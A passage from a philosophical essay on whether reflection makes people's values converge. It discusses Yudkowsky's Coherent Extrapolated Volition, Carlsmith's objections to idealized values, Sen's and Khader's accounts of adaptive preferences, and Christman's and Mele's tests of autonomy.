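Philosophers disagree about how much weight initial judgements should have, but path dependence is possible either way. Catherine Elgin gives them some priority, so a person needs a reason to abandon them. This makes people harder to sway with a clever argument, but it also preserves differences between those who started with different judgements. Michael DePaul allows a person to abandon her initial judgements completely, as in a conversion to the ideas of Marx or Nietzsche. Her final view then depends less on where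 she started and more on which of the two she finds convincing.

T. M. Scanlon responds to conflicting equilibria by investigating how they arose. If two people disagree after careful reflection, they can go back to the point where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. This seems promising for the woman in the sect, who might find that she accepted a principle only because she believed something false about the sect's leader. If neither person can find a mistake on either side, Scanlon thinks both views may be equally justified, which he calls pluralism rather than relativism. That conclusion is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the hope that reflection would remove the difference.

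### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) uses an idealization procedure to propose a goal for an artificial intelligence (AI) powerful enough to determine the future of humanity. The AI would aim for roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further in each other's company.

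Yudkowsky illustrates the basic idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Most people would say that Fred "really" wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. It is harder to say what Fred wants when he would need years of education to understand the question. Yudkowsky accepts that Fred would probably reach different answers in different possible futures, but thinks that Fred's existing wishes already rule some answers out. For example, Fred would not want anyone to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a solar system is.

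Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways in which an extrapolation can go wrong:

- *Spread* is unpredictability about what an improved person would want. The woman who has just arrived in a new city has a good deal of it, since whether she will want mountains or choral music depends on a colleague's health.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if she had one and demand it if she did not.
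- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.

A wish to be a better person can reduce the spread of outcomes. Someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were nicer. The wish can also increase the spread, because someone who has not decided what kind of person to become may be undecided about everything that follows from that decision.

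Yudkowsky did not assume that everyone's extrapolated wishes would agree. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explains that "coherent" refers to the parts of an extrapolation on which the AI should act. Where there are several attractors, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not choose between them. Coherence also differs from majority rule, because a strong and consistent preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if humanity's remote descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand, Yudkowsky thinks the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but not fill their lives with them. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer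 or shut down instead of guessing.

This makes disagreement less dangerous but does not remove it. If extrapolations of the same newcomer split evenly between two lives, the procedure leaves the decision to her, and she will presumably decide as she would have anyway. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an older page on the same idea, reports that Yudkowsky considered his essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it. The page also lists, among the proposal's main problems, the possibility that human values may not converge.

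### An argument about attractors

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, expressed more confidence that people's values would converge. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he considers a small group of people who have to use AI to prevent a catastrophe and could impose their own opinions on everyone who comes after them. He thinks they should instead hand the future to some process that allows for moral growth. Researchers in his field often say that if the group does this properly, it should not matter who is in it, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well". In the climbing model, this would be a single attractor with everyone in its basin. Soares guesses that extrapolating his own values would lead to almost the same result as extrapolating humanity's, perhaps because his improved self would choose to consult everyone else.

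A reader replied that this was "literally false". In the reader's view, almost any person or society could settle on many different views through reflection, and no starting point or procedure is neutral. There are many ways to work out what the same people would want if they were wiser, and whoever chooses one influences the result. The reader borrowed a comparison from the writer Scott Alexander. Several train lines in San Francisco share the same track as far as West Oakland, so until then it makes no difference which one a passenger follows. Moral theories similarly agree about familiar cases but diverge on others, and their agreement about the familiar cases doesn't show which theory is right about the rest.

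Another reader defended Soares. People might never agree about chocolate and vanilla ice cream, but they can each eat what they like. The defender expected broad agreement on questions such as whether slavery is wrong, because human brains are similar and moral views have already converged a great deal. A Catholic and a hedonist want very different worlds now, but the defender thought that Catholicism was false and that Catholics would give it up on reflection.

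The two readers disagreed less than it might appear. The critic accepted that several procedures could give good results, much as a beef stew and a thirty-course tasting menu can both be good meals. The defender accepted that some differences would remain, but the two disagreed about whether these would be matters of taste, like preferences in ice cream, or serious moral disagreements, like one over slavery. The defender's example of Catholicism also shows how much a person's confidence that others will come to agree can depend on what that person already believes, since a Catholic could equally expect the hedonist to change his mind.

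### Carlsmith's objections

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of her would value it. On this view, the thing's value comes from the idealized person's valuing it, so the procedure for idealizing her has to supply the standard itself, with no independent value to test it against.

Choosing a procedure for reflection that preserves a person's values would be easy if people were like the consumers in Stigler and Becker's theory, whose utility function never changes. An economist could give such a person more information, let her think faster and check that her utility function was still the same. Carlsmith makes the same point about an imaginary robot whose code contains the goal of making paperclips. Human beings have no such code, and their desires, habits and principles are tangled together,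 so nobody can tell by inspection whether a procedure has preserved a person's values or replaced them. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure.

The first is to give the person full information, whatever her own views about idealization. This seems neutral because the facts are the same for everyone, but Carlsmith suspects that even if she eventually learned them all, her values might depend on the order in which she learned them, just as a taste for climbing depended on whether the holiday or the fall came first. He also doubts that information could resolve conflicts between her desires. If the facts she knows now don't settle whether she should care more about adventure or company, he sees no reason why more facts would.

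The philosopher David Sobel raised a related problem in 1994. To compare two lives fully, a person would need to know what it is like to live each one. If she lives as a climber first and then as a chorister, the first life will affect how she experiences the second. She could forget the first life before starting the second, but she would then have to recover both sets of memories to compare the lives, and it is unclear whose preferences she would use.

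Information can also change values in ways that are hard to classify. Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists without containing any false statement or bad argument. An altruist who learned of this effect might regard the novel as brainwashing, but would regard it as a revelation after reading it. Someone with full information would have read the novel, so full information would make her an egoist unless another book reversed the effect.

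The second way is to let a person's actual attitudes determine the procedure. If she trusts calm reflection more than excitement, her idealized self should reflect calmly. But she may be as uncertain about how to reflect as she is about what to value. She could not then settle the matter by using the procedure she favours, just as a committee that cannot agree on a voting system cannot settle that disagreement by a vote. If she had to choose, her choice might depend on the weather or on what she had recently read.

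Carlsmith also asks why attitudes about procedures should have authority over all the others. Suppose a woman wants a colleague to fail but wishes she did not want this. Most idealization procedures would keep the wish and remove the desire. But she actually has both attitudes, and showing that one should overrule the other requires a further argument. A person could also be mistaken about procedures. The woman in the sect might sincerely endorse a way of reflecting in which she reads only what the leader recommends.

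The third way is to choose the procedure that the person would endorse if she were idealized, for example by being better informed. But someone must first decide how to idealize her. The approval of the person a procedure produces is not enough, because almost any procedure could win it. A woman whom the sect has converted may think that she first saw clearly when she joined, and the climber and the chorister may each be grateful for what they learned from their friends. Carlsmith's extreme example is a person brainwashed into valuing only paperclips, who could regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

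Specifying a very thorough procedure does not seem to stop the regress, because any stopping point looks arbitrary if the procedure is supposed to define what is valuable for a person. Ten copies of her could think for a thousand years and check each other's steps, but Carlsmith replies that a hundred copies could check the ten, and that a billion years would be better than a thousand.

It may be more promising for someone to make one modest improvement at a time, approving each beforehand, than to leap to a fully informed version of themselves. Carlsmith regards this as a reasonable way to decide whom to trust. A sect would find it harder to pass this test than to win its converts' approval afterwards. But small steps can still lead to very different places. In the climbing model, women who start at 0.39 and 0.41 could each approve every small change in their taste and still end up at opposite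 extremes.

Carlsmith thinks idealization can still be useful. A person's idealized selves might disagree about much and still agree that she should not torture cats or devote her life to eating bricks. If every plausible version of her would reject something, she has good reason to avoid it, even if no single version has the authority to decide what she should do instead. Any of them might also create a better world, from her present point of view, than she could without further reflection. He compares them to people who have not agreed on a voting system but can all reject one that would be disastrous for everyone.

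This partial agreement may be enough to condemn the gambler's life, and perhaps the sect, but it would not be enough to decide between the climbers and the choir. Carlsmith thinks it is an empirical question whether idealized values would agree more than this. He guesses that agents across the multiverse, a far wider group than human beings, would disagree a lot, and that the values an individual reached would be fairly sensitive to where she started.

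### Coherent people who never agree

Smith argued that rational people would converge, partly because they would make their desires more coherent. Sobel replied in 1999 that coherence gives no reason to expect convergence. Two people could each make their desires consistent and still want different things.

In a 2009 article, Sharon Street defended the possibility of people who are perfectly coherent and very strange. Rawls had imagined a man whose only aim is to count blades of grass. Parfit had imagined one who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday, and regarded this indifference as plainly irrational. Street argued that such a man would not be making a mistake if none of his other attitudes conflicted with his indifference. In her view, he seems mistaken because readers picture an otherwise ordinary man, who would regret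 his indifference when Tuesday came. A fully coherent man would be so different from other people that their intuitions about him are unreliable.

Smith could answer that a unified set of desires would not contain an arbitrary exception for one day of the week. This has some force against the man who makes an exception for Tuesdays, but not against the grass-counter, whose desires are about as unified as desires can be. To rule out the grass-counter, Smith would have to say that some aims are irrational in themselves, however well they cohere with a person's other desires.

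These examples show that coherence alone does not guarantee agreement. They are weaker evidence that people would disagree, since no known person resembles either man. A defender of Soares could accept everything Street says and still expect creatures with similar brains and needs to reach similar conclusions.

### Convergence in a larger population

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt even this. They ask whether most people with power, in reasonably good conditions, would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to act on it. The motivation has to be a concern for whatever is best, so a woman who devotes herself to fighting poverty would not count if she would carry on after learning that something else mattered more.

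One reason for optimism is that people already agree about a good deal. Almost everyone thinks health and wealth are good, for example. But Forethought argues that people agree on this largely because health and wealth are useful for many different purposes. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants can both support hospitals. With enough technology, though, the first might try to create an unchanging state of bliss in which people have hardly any desires left to satisfy, and the second would find that a poor sort of life.

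People also agree because disagreement has bad consequences for them. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under intense pressure from the American government, after its president announced a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views have had little chance to diverge. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres will still be close to each other, whatever directions they choose, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.

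Advanced AI could help people avoid errors of fact and logic, and each person might run billions of simulated reflections to see where her thinking would lead. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to help but don't think it will be enough. A person may not want to follow the advice of a self who has reflected for a million years. If that self said it was wrong to favour her partner over strangers, and that she should spend the money for his birthday present on somebody else, she might well buy the present anyway.

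Their main argument has two parts, depending on whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, careful reasoners may be more likely to discover them. But the truth could be very strange, and people could learn it without being motivated to act on it. If believing a moral truth did automatically motivate people, some would avoid learning it.

If there are no independent moral truths, a person's idealized values may be closer to what she already cares about, but different people have less reason to reach the same values. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain most of it and what kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently. If no fact settles these questions, their agreement would be a very unlikely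 coincidence. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give simplicity and how far to move from their present values.

This argument is strongest against exact agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill require exact agreement because they believe that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one. On that assumption, two utilitarians who disagree slightly about happiness could each think that the other's ideal future loses most of the possible value. Someone who rejects the assumption could accept the rest of their reasoning and still hope that people will agree closely enough. Forethought is more hopeful about bargains between groups that never agree. For example, if one group wanted a pleasant life for people like us and another wanted as much happiness as possible, the first could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies.

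The climber and the chorister would need only rough agreement. They could accept that gambling away one's savings is a mistake without sharing a theory of happiness. But the obstacles to shared motivation still apply to them. After years of reflection, the climber might conclude that she would have done more good with a choir, yet continue to climb.

### Agreement without correctness

Even if everyone converged, they could all be wrong. In a variant of the carbon-tax example, the true success rate is 65 per cent, but both women are sure that it is either 20 or 40 per cent. They agree on which rates are possible but not on how likely each is. The climber gives the higher figure a probability of 90 per cent, and the chorister gives it 10 per cent. They then see 13 successes in 20 cases. This result is about 1,100 times more likely if the rate is 40 per cent than if it is 20, so the chorister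 becomes 99 per cent certain of the higher figure and the climber is surer still. They now agree almost completely on a rate that is too low.

Richard Brandt, a critic of Rawls, objected that reflection may leave a person with beliefs that are as coherent as a good piece of fiction and no more credible. If two people begin with the same prejudice, they may each build a consistent set of principles around it and take the other's agreement as confirmation.

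People can also converge because of forces that have little to do with good reasoning. Moral views in industrial countries have become more liberal, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that this might be because liberal societies grew richer, or because trade and the risk of war encouraged conformity. Anyone brought up with the resulting values will see the change as progress. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about ideas so potent that people who consider them are likely to adopt them and never give them up. Carlsmith imagines that all his idealized selves adopt such an idea on the way to full information. All his possible paths would then end in the same place, and the result would look like the convergence that some people hope for.

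The same thing can happen in the climbing model. If the dividing point fell from 0.4 to 0, perhaps because the city's only choir closed and everyone's friends took up climbing, every woman with any taste for climbing would end at 1. The lasting differences would disappear, but climbing would be no better a way to spend a life than before.

Parfit treats agreement as evidence of truth, and as stronger evidence the more independently people reached it. A hundred people who became egoists after reading the same novel provide little more evidence for egoism than one. If people from very different societies reached the same conclusion by different arguments, their agreement would be much harder to explain away. Smith connects agreement with reasons more directly, because he holds that a person's reasons depend on what fully rational people would all want. But he still needs some way other than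 agreement to distinguish fully rational people from people whom some powerful influence has made alike.

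## The view that some endpoints are worse

If people can agree and all be wrong, someone can also be content and still be badly off. The gambler who hates gambling is an easy case, because she condemns her own life. The claim that a life has gone badly is harder to defend when the woman living it has settled into it, approves of it and would refuse an offer to change. Those who make this claim can accept that she is happy, but they think her contentment is weak evidence of how well she is doing if she has learned to want only what was available. An adaptive preference is one that someone has formed or lowered to fit the few options she has.

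### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster explains adaptive preferences with a fable. A starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, cannot reach them and says they are too green. Elster asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if people may already have come to want only what it allows them. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he was sure he would never get them, yet a utilitarian who aims for the greatest total satisfaction would see no loss in keeping them from him.

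Suppose a farmer has one bunch of grapes to give away and wants it to produce as much satisfaction as possible. The fox would gain 8 units from it and a badger would gain 3, so the farmer should choose the fox. After a year in which he cannot reach any grapes, the fox no longer wants them and would gain 0, so by the same rule the farmer should now choose the badger. The fox has lost his claim to grapes because he went without them. A government that built schools only where parents asked for them could make a similar mistake by overlooking parents who had stopped wanting schools because they had none.

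La Fontaine's fox has a false belief about the grapes, which tasting one could correct. A different fox might know that the grapes were sweet and stop wanting them anyway. More information would not help him, so the hope that evidence will remove differences between people is less relevant to him.

Elster distinguishes this process from deliberately changing one's own desires. A Stoic or a Buddhist who trains herself to want only what she can have knows what she is doing and has a reason for it. The fox's desire fades without his choosing or noticing it, and Elster considers the result irrational for that reason. A climber with a ruined knee might set out to acquire a taste for singing, or she might come to think climbers vulgar and believe she had always thought so. She could end up equally happy in a choir either way, but only the second change resembles the fox's.

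Elster's distinction between preferences that people shape deliberately and those that adapt without their choosing is less useful for deciding whose life is worse. A slave who deliberately suppresses her wish for freedom through years of Stoic discipline is still a slave. Most people stop minding, without deciding to, that they will not be concert pianists, and this seems to do them no harm. La Fontaine ends his fable of the fox and the grapes by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain. Elster's account gives a reason to distrust some preferences as evidence, but showing that the people who have them are badly off takes a further argument.

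### Deprivation without complaint

Sen (1987) argues in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that people who have been poor for a long time may resign themselves to poverty, take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems feasible. This protects them from disappointment, but a measure of happiness or satisfied desire will then record little of what they lack. Sen holds that an underfed and overworked person is deprived whatever the measure shows.

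Amartya Sen proposes judging people's well-being by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable disease, reading and writing, and appearing in public without shame. He calls these achievements "functionings" and the ability to achieve them "capabilities". Hunger and disease harm a woman even if nobody has asked her how she is, or if she answers by describing how her family is, as observers have often reported of women in rural India.

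Survival is one measure that does not depend on anyone's expectations. When Sen wrote, there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America but only 97 in the poorer countries taken together. He calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women with the average African ratio. These figures are strong evidence of neglect, though they don't show that the women who suffered it were content.

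Sen also explains how such an arrangement can sustain itself, and his explanation makes it a good example of an attractor. He treats a household as a group whose members gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gain. Suppose a couple have 100 units of well-being to share and would have 20 each if they separated. In a simple version of a rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash, each gets what they would have alone plus half of the gain from cooperating, so they end up with 50 each. If the wife has no schooling and would have nothing on her own, the gain is 80, so the husband ends up with 60 and the wife with 40.

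Sen does not commit to an exact rule for the division, but he thinks two other things push it in the same direction. A woman will get less if her family thinks she contributes little, and less again if she attaches little value to her own well-being as distinct from her family's, so her acceptance of her position helps to keep her in it. The better-placed partner can then acquire more education and experience, which strengthens his position in the next round, and parents pass the pattern on to their children. Sen calls this "feedback transmission" and remarks that how the inequality began may not matter very much.

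Work outside the home can weaken this cycle. Sen cites Zarina Bhatty's study of women in the cigarette industry of Allahabad. Most of them had more money to spend and more say in spending it, and said their families treated them better because they earned. But Maria Mies found that the lacemakers of Narsapur benefited little from their earnings. They worked at home, and although their lace sold on the world market, they regarded lacemaking as a spare-time activity.

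A comparison of five regions in Africa and Asia gives some support to the same idea. In sub-Saharan Africa, 65 women did paid or other "economic" work for every 100 men who did, and women's life expectancy was 7 per cent higher than men's. In southern Asia, 34 women did such work for every 100 men who did, and women's life expectancy was 1 per cent lower than men's. Northern Africa doesn't fit this pattern well, because only 16 women did such work for every 100 men who did, yet women's life expectancy was 5 per cent higher than men's. Sen draws no definite conclusion from five regions.

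Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, makes a similar case against relying on satisfied preferences. She describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They seem not to have been angry about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began to demand improvements, so the programme might have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey. Nussbaum goes further than Sen by listing ten central capabilities that every government should secure for its people. Sen has resisted a fixed list, partly because what makes a life fulfilling varies from person to person.

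### The Singur survey

Sen's best-known evidence that people can get used to poor health comes from Singur, a rural area near Calcutta. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the area in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, and Lal and Seal (1949) published the results as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen notes that nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or "indifferent", compared with about 2.5 per cent of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two descriptions. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so Sen thought it unlikely that they were so much healthier and concluded that they had learned to expect little.

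This contrast is striking, but it could have other causes. Wives were usually younger than their husbands, and widowers could remarry more easily than widows, so the two groups may have differed in age. The famine may have killed the weakest widows before anyone could ask them. A widow who depended on her husband's relatives might also have thought it unwise to complain in front of them, whatever she believed. Even if the widows did expect poor health, that would not show that they preferred it or would have refused a doctor's help.

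Later research suggests that expectations affect such answers without making them worthless. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used a national survey from 1995–96 that asked older people to rate their health and recorded their disabilities and illnesses. Region generally had a significant effect on how women perceived their health. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* cites this research as evidence that people's own reports are reliable in India once researchers account for region. It would therefore be a mistake to take the Singur widows' answers at face value or to assume that poor women's reports contain no information.

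### One woman, three standards

Suppose a forty-year-old woman cannot read. Her parents sent her brothers to school and kept her at home. A charity opens a free evening class for women in her village, and she says she doesn't want to go.

If the standard is felt happiness, she has lost nothing. She rates her life 9 out of 10 and her educated brother rates his 7. The class might even make her less happy for a while, since she would find out how often the shopkeeper has overcharged her.

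Another standard is what she would want if she were well informed. She might well want to read if she knew about the shopkeeper, but some benefits of reading, such as the pleasure of a novel, are hard to appreciate beforehand. Her answer could also depend on whether she is asked about the class or about school. With weak eyes and four children, she might sensibly decide that the class is not worth her evenings and still wish she had gone to school at six. Her refusal of the class is therefore poor evidence that missing school left her no worse off.

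Sen's standard is what the woman is able to do and be. She cannot check a contract, write to her son or read the dose on a bottle of medicine, and this is a loss whether or not she minds. A neighbour who can read but never opens a book has not suffered the same loss, because the standard concerns abilities rather than their use. Somebody still has to decide which abilities matter and how much. The woman may recognise two hundred plants that her brother cannot tell apart, and Sen accepts that such different abilities have no common unit.

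The three standards agree about a woman who is miserable because she cannot read and who would still want to read if she were fully informed about it. They disagree about each of the three women in the table, none of whom can read.

| Woman | Felt happiness | Informed preference | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, but would want to read if she knew more | No loss | Loss | Loss |
| Content, and would still not want to read | No loss | No loss | Loss |
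| Unhappy because her neighbours look down on her, but would still not want to read | Loss | No loss | Loss |

The woman in the middle row is the hardest case for the view that some endpoints are worse. She is happy, and no better-informed version of her would object to her situation. A defender of Sen's ability standard could reply that if she misreads a medicine bottle, her child will fall ill whatever she thinks of reading. But she presumably wants her child to be well, so this harm matters by her own standards too. The ability standard is easiest to defend when the missing ability would serve something the person already wants. The claim that she is worse off without novels is more controversial, because she would not care for them even if she knew what they were like.

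### Preferences that are really bargains

Anyone applying these standards first needs to know whether the woman has the preference they attribute to her. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader argues that outsiders often mistake a reasonable response to bad options for a damaged preference. She describes three such mistakes, all of which are possible in the case of the evening class.

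An outsider may mistake someone's best choice in a bad situation for what she wants overall. The woman may refuse the class because the walk home is dangerous after dark. If the charity held it next door and she came, that would show that her preference had not been the problem.

An outsider may also overlook a trade-off between different parts of a good life. Khader gives the example of a woman who risks catching HIV because she fears that refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband, whose income and protection she needs. She doesn't want unprotected sex at that risk, and she doesn't undervalue her health. Similarly, the woman in the village might value reading but value peace at home more.

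Finally, an outsider may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. If the woman is respected for her knowledge of plants and songs, a visitor who asks only about books may overlook much of what is good in her life.

Khader defines adaptive preferences more narrowly than Elster does. She counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and might change if the person examined it and experienced better conditions. It does not have to be irrational or unconscious. She also denies that people with adaptive preferences generally fail to want what is good for them. For example, a woman may accept that her husband eats first and still fight for her daughter's schooling.

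Ann Cudd, a philosopher who reviewed the book, doubts this definition is narrow enough. Khader allows that a person can act rationally on an adaptive preference, in which case the right response is to change her conditions, not her preference. Cudd asks why anyone should then call the preference adaptive, since nothing is wrong with it. It would be clearer to call it a choice made under bad conditions.

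Evidence about how often people adapt is mixed. Clark (2007), in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, concludes from the available research that the poor do not always adapt to poverty by suppressing their hopes, and that when they do, the adaptation often seems less damaging than philosophers and economists have supposed. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate position after gaining access to small loans, which suggests that their preference is not just a bargain they made because they had no money of their own. The essay suggests that they prefer this position partly because of the recognition they get from other people, which a loan does not replace.

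### Paternalism

Many people object that it is disrespectful to tell a contented woman that her life has gone badly, and worse to act on that opinion. But judging a life doesn't require interfering with it. The charity can believe that the woman would be better off if she could read, and still let her decline the class. It can offer the class, and perhaps pay for childcare, without removing any option she had before.

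Deferring to stated preferences can be disrespectful too. If officials build schools only where women ask for them, women who have learned not to ask will get the fewest. Sen warns against the opposite error of treating women as passive recipients of help. He thinks women's own political activity is especially important in changing how people perceive their needs.

Khader replies that institutions should work out the aim and the method together with the people they want to help. They would begin with only a vague idea of flourishing, which she thinks people in most cultures could accept, and make it more precise through discussion. This answers much of the objection if the people concerned want to flourish, but Khader admits that some do not and that her theory has difficulty with them. Cudd suggests looking at the effects on others. For example, a woman who sees no use in schooling may keep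 her daughters at home without their consent.

### Disability and mere difference

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has shown that the idea of adaptive preference can easily mislead people. Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they would not want a cure. Observers who cannot believe this often conclude that disabled people have adapted to a misfortune, though nobody explains a sighted person's contentment as an adaptation to being sighted. Barnes replies that this conclusion assumes disability is a misfortune, which is the point in dispute.

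A doctor in 1950 could have used the same reasoning about a gay man who said he was happy as he was. The man had fewer options than other people, and he approved of a life that the doctor thought inferior. Today most readers would say the man was right about his life and that the doctor had mistaken prejudice for medical knowledge.

In *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes distinguishes a "bad difference", which makes people worse off in itself, from a "mere difference", which does not. A mere difference can still involve losses. A deaf person misses out on birdsong, just as a man misses out on pregnancy, but neither loss proves that the person's life is worse overall. People with a mere difference can also be disadvantaged because others treat them badly. Barnes argues that physical disability is a mere difference in this sense.

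Critics can reply that some conditions cause pain or early death in any society, and that a disability usually closes off more activities than it opens. But they have to argue for this directly. They cannot dismiss disabled people's testimony as adaptive and then treat the lack of contrary testimony as evidence. The same applies to the woman who cannot read. An observer cannot infer that she is well off because she is content, or that she is badly off because she is content with less than the observer would want.

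### Telling a worse endpoint from a different one

At six, the woman in the village may have had no opinion about school. If she had gone, she would now rate her educated life 9 and the alternative 4. She didn't go, and she rates her present life 9 and the educated one 4. The climber and the chorister gave the same ratings in the mirrored case. Anyone who thinks that missing school was a worse outcome, but missing the climbing wall was not, must distinguish the cases by something other than the ratings.

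An endpoint might be worse because people who reach it lose some ability, but the climber and the chorister each lack abilities the other has. Reading may be different because it is useful in almost any life. The climber reads guidebooks, the chorister reads the words of her songs, and each would be worse off by her own standards if she couldn't. Few people who don't climb need to hang from their fingertips. This explains why missing school seems worse than missing the climbing wall. It also counts against the sect, since money and a family are useful to people with very different aims. But hearing is useful in many lives too, so this test implies that deafness is a serious loss unless it also counts what deaf people have instead, such as a sign language and a community that uses it. Deciding how much weight to give these brings back the disagreement between Barnes and her critics.

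Another test is whether the person had fewer options than others. The woman's brothers went to school and she did not, whereas anyone in the city could have gone climbing. This inequality is a good reason to look closely at her preference, but a preference formed under bad conditions can still be good. A prisoner who discovers poetry because the prison library has nothing else may love it for the rest of his life, and he is no worse off for loving it. Someone with every advantage can still end up gambling away her savings. Khader's definition avoids this problem by requiring both bad conditions and a preference that is inconsistent with flourishing, but applying it requires some independent way to recognise flourishing.

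In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed a test for which of two pleasures is more desirable. It is the one that almost everyone who has experienced both clearly prefers, as long as they don't prefer it because they feel morally obliged to. Mill thought these judges would favour pleasures that use the mind. A fool may prefer his own life to that of Socrates, but his preference doesn't count under this test because he has experienced only his own.

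This test seems to give the right result for the climbers and the choir. People who have been serious about both would probably disagree about which was better, and nobody would conclude that either life was a misfortune. It also lets disabled people speak as experts, because many became disabled as adults and so have lived both with and without a disability.

Path dependence complicates this, though, because experiencing a way of life can change how a person judges it. Altruists who read Carlsmith's imaginary novel, which turns them into egoists, would know both states and prefer egoism. A majority of competent judges might show only that more people had moved in one direction than the other.

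Suppose 200 people have lived in both state A and state B, and 90 per cent of them prefer whichever they entered last. If 190 moved from A to B and 10 moved from B to A, then 171 of the first group and 1 of the second prefer B. That makes 86 per cent of all the judges, even though neither state has any advantage apart from coming last. Mill's test is more reliable if the judges who moved in each direction are counted separately:

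| Pattern | Moved from A to B, now prefer B | Moved from B to A, now prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| B seems better | 90% | 80% |
| People prefer the state they are in | 90% | 10% |
| People miss the state they left | 10% | 90% |

The middle pattern is a mirrored case, and only the first pattern is good evidence that A is worse. With reading, nearly all the movement is in one direction, since people who learn to read rarely forget how. But a stroke can take the ability away, and few people who lose it this way are likely to be glad. A stroke does other damage too, but their testimony is still useful because so few people have gone from reading to not reading and can compare the two.

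The sect is a harder case. Converts have known life outside and prefer the sect, while most people who have left prefer life outside. This looks like the middle pattern, but people who choose to join or leave tend to be those who were already unhappy where they were. Members who had to leave for an unrelated reason, such as the group dissolving after its leader died, would be more informative. If most of them had approved of the sect until its last day but were glad a few years later that it was gone, their change of mind would be better evidence against it than the complaints of those who chose to leave.

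## The view that the route is what counts

Elster distrusted the fox's change of heart largely because the fox neither chose it nor noticed it. Some philosophers apply this suspicion much more widely, to any endpoint that a person reached in the wrong way, whatever the endpoint is like. On this view, how the sect recruited the woman matters much more in judging it than her contentment ten years later.

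People who ask where a preference came from usually want to know whether it is really the person's own, while those who ask where a belief came from usually want to know whether it is likely to be true. A bad route can count against a preference or a belief, but for different reasons.

### Would she have resisted?

In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed a test for whether a person is autonomous, or self-governing, with respect to a particular desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out its three conditions. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Second, her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

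The climber probably passes this test. She may not have noticed her taste growing, but if someone had told her that pleasant company was turning her into a climber, she would not have objected. The woman in the sect fails if its members kept her too tired to think, or if she would have left on learning why they were so attentive. The result doesn't depend on what the desire is for, so a woman devoted to famine relief could fail while a devoted gambler passes.

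The test gives odd results for children. Suppose a boy's parents make him practise the piano, and he tries hard not to enjoy it. At forty he plays every evening. He fails the test because he resisted, though few people would deny that his love of music is now his own. A girl from a strict home might pass the test for a bad reason, because obedience was the first thing she learned and it never occurred to her to object. Christman could reply that her upbringing inhibited her reflection, but every upbringing influences what a child would think of resisting.

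Christman's later version of the test depends more on the person's present attitude. A desire is autonomous only if she would not feel alienated from it when she considers it together with an accurate account of how she came to have it. The pianist now passes, but so might a convert who is grateful to the sect for tricking her into joining, because she judges the trick by the values it gave her.

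### Two psychological twins

Alfred Mele devised a well-known case in which two people end up with the same values and differ only in how they came to have them. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has concluded, after years of careful thought, that many things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much. If she reflects on her new priorities, she endorses them, just as Ann endorses her own.

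Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous in living by these values and that Beth is not. Since the two women now have the same values, the difference has to lie in their pasts. Beth fails Christman's original test, because she would have fought the dean's scheme if she had known about it, but she might well pass his later one.

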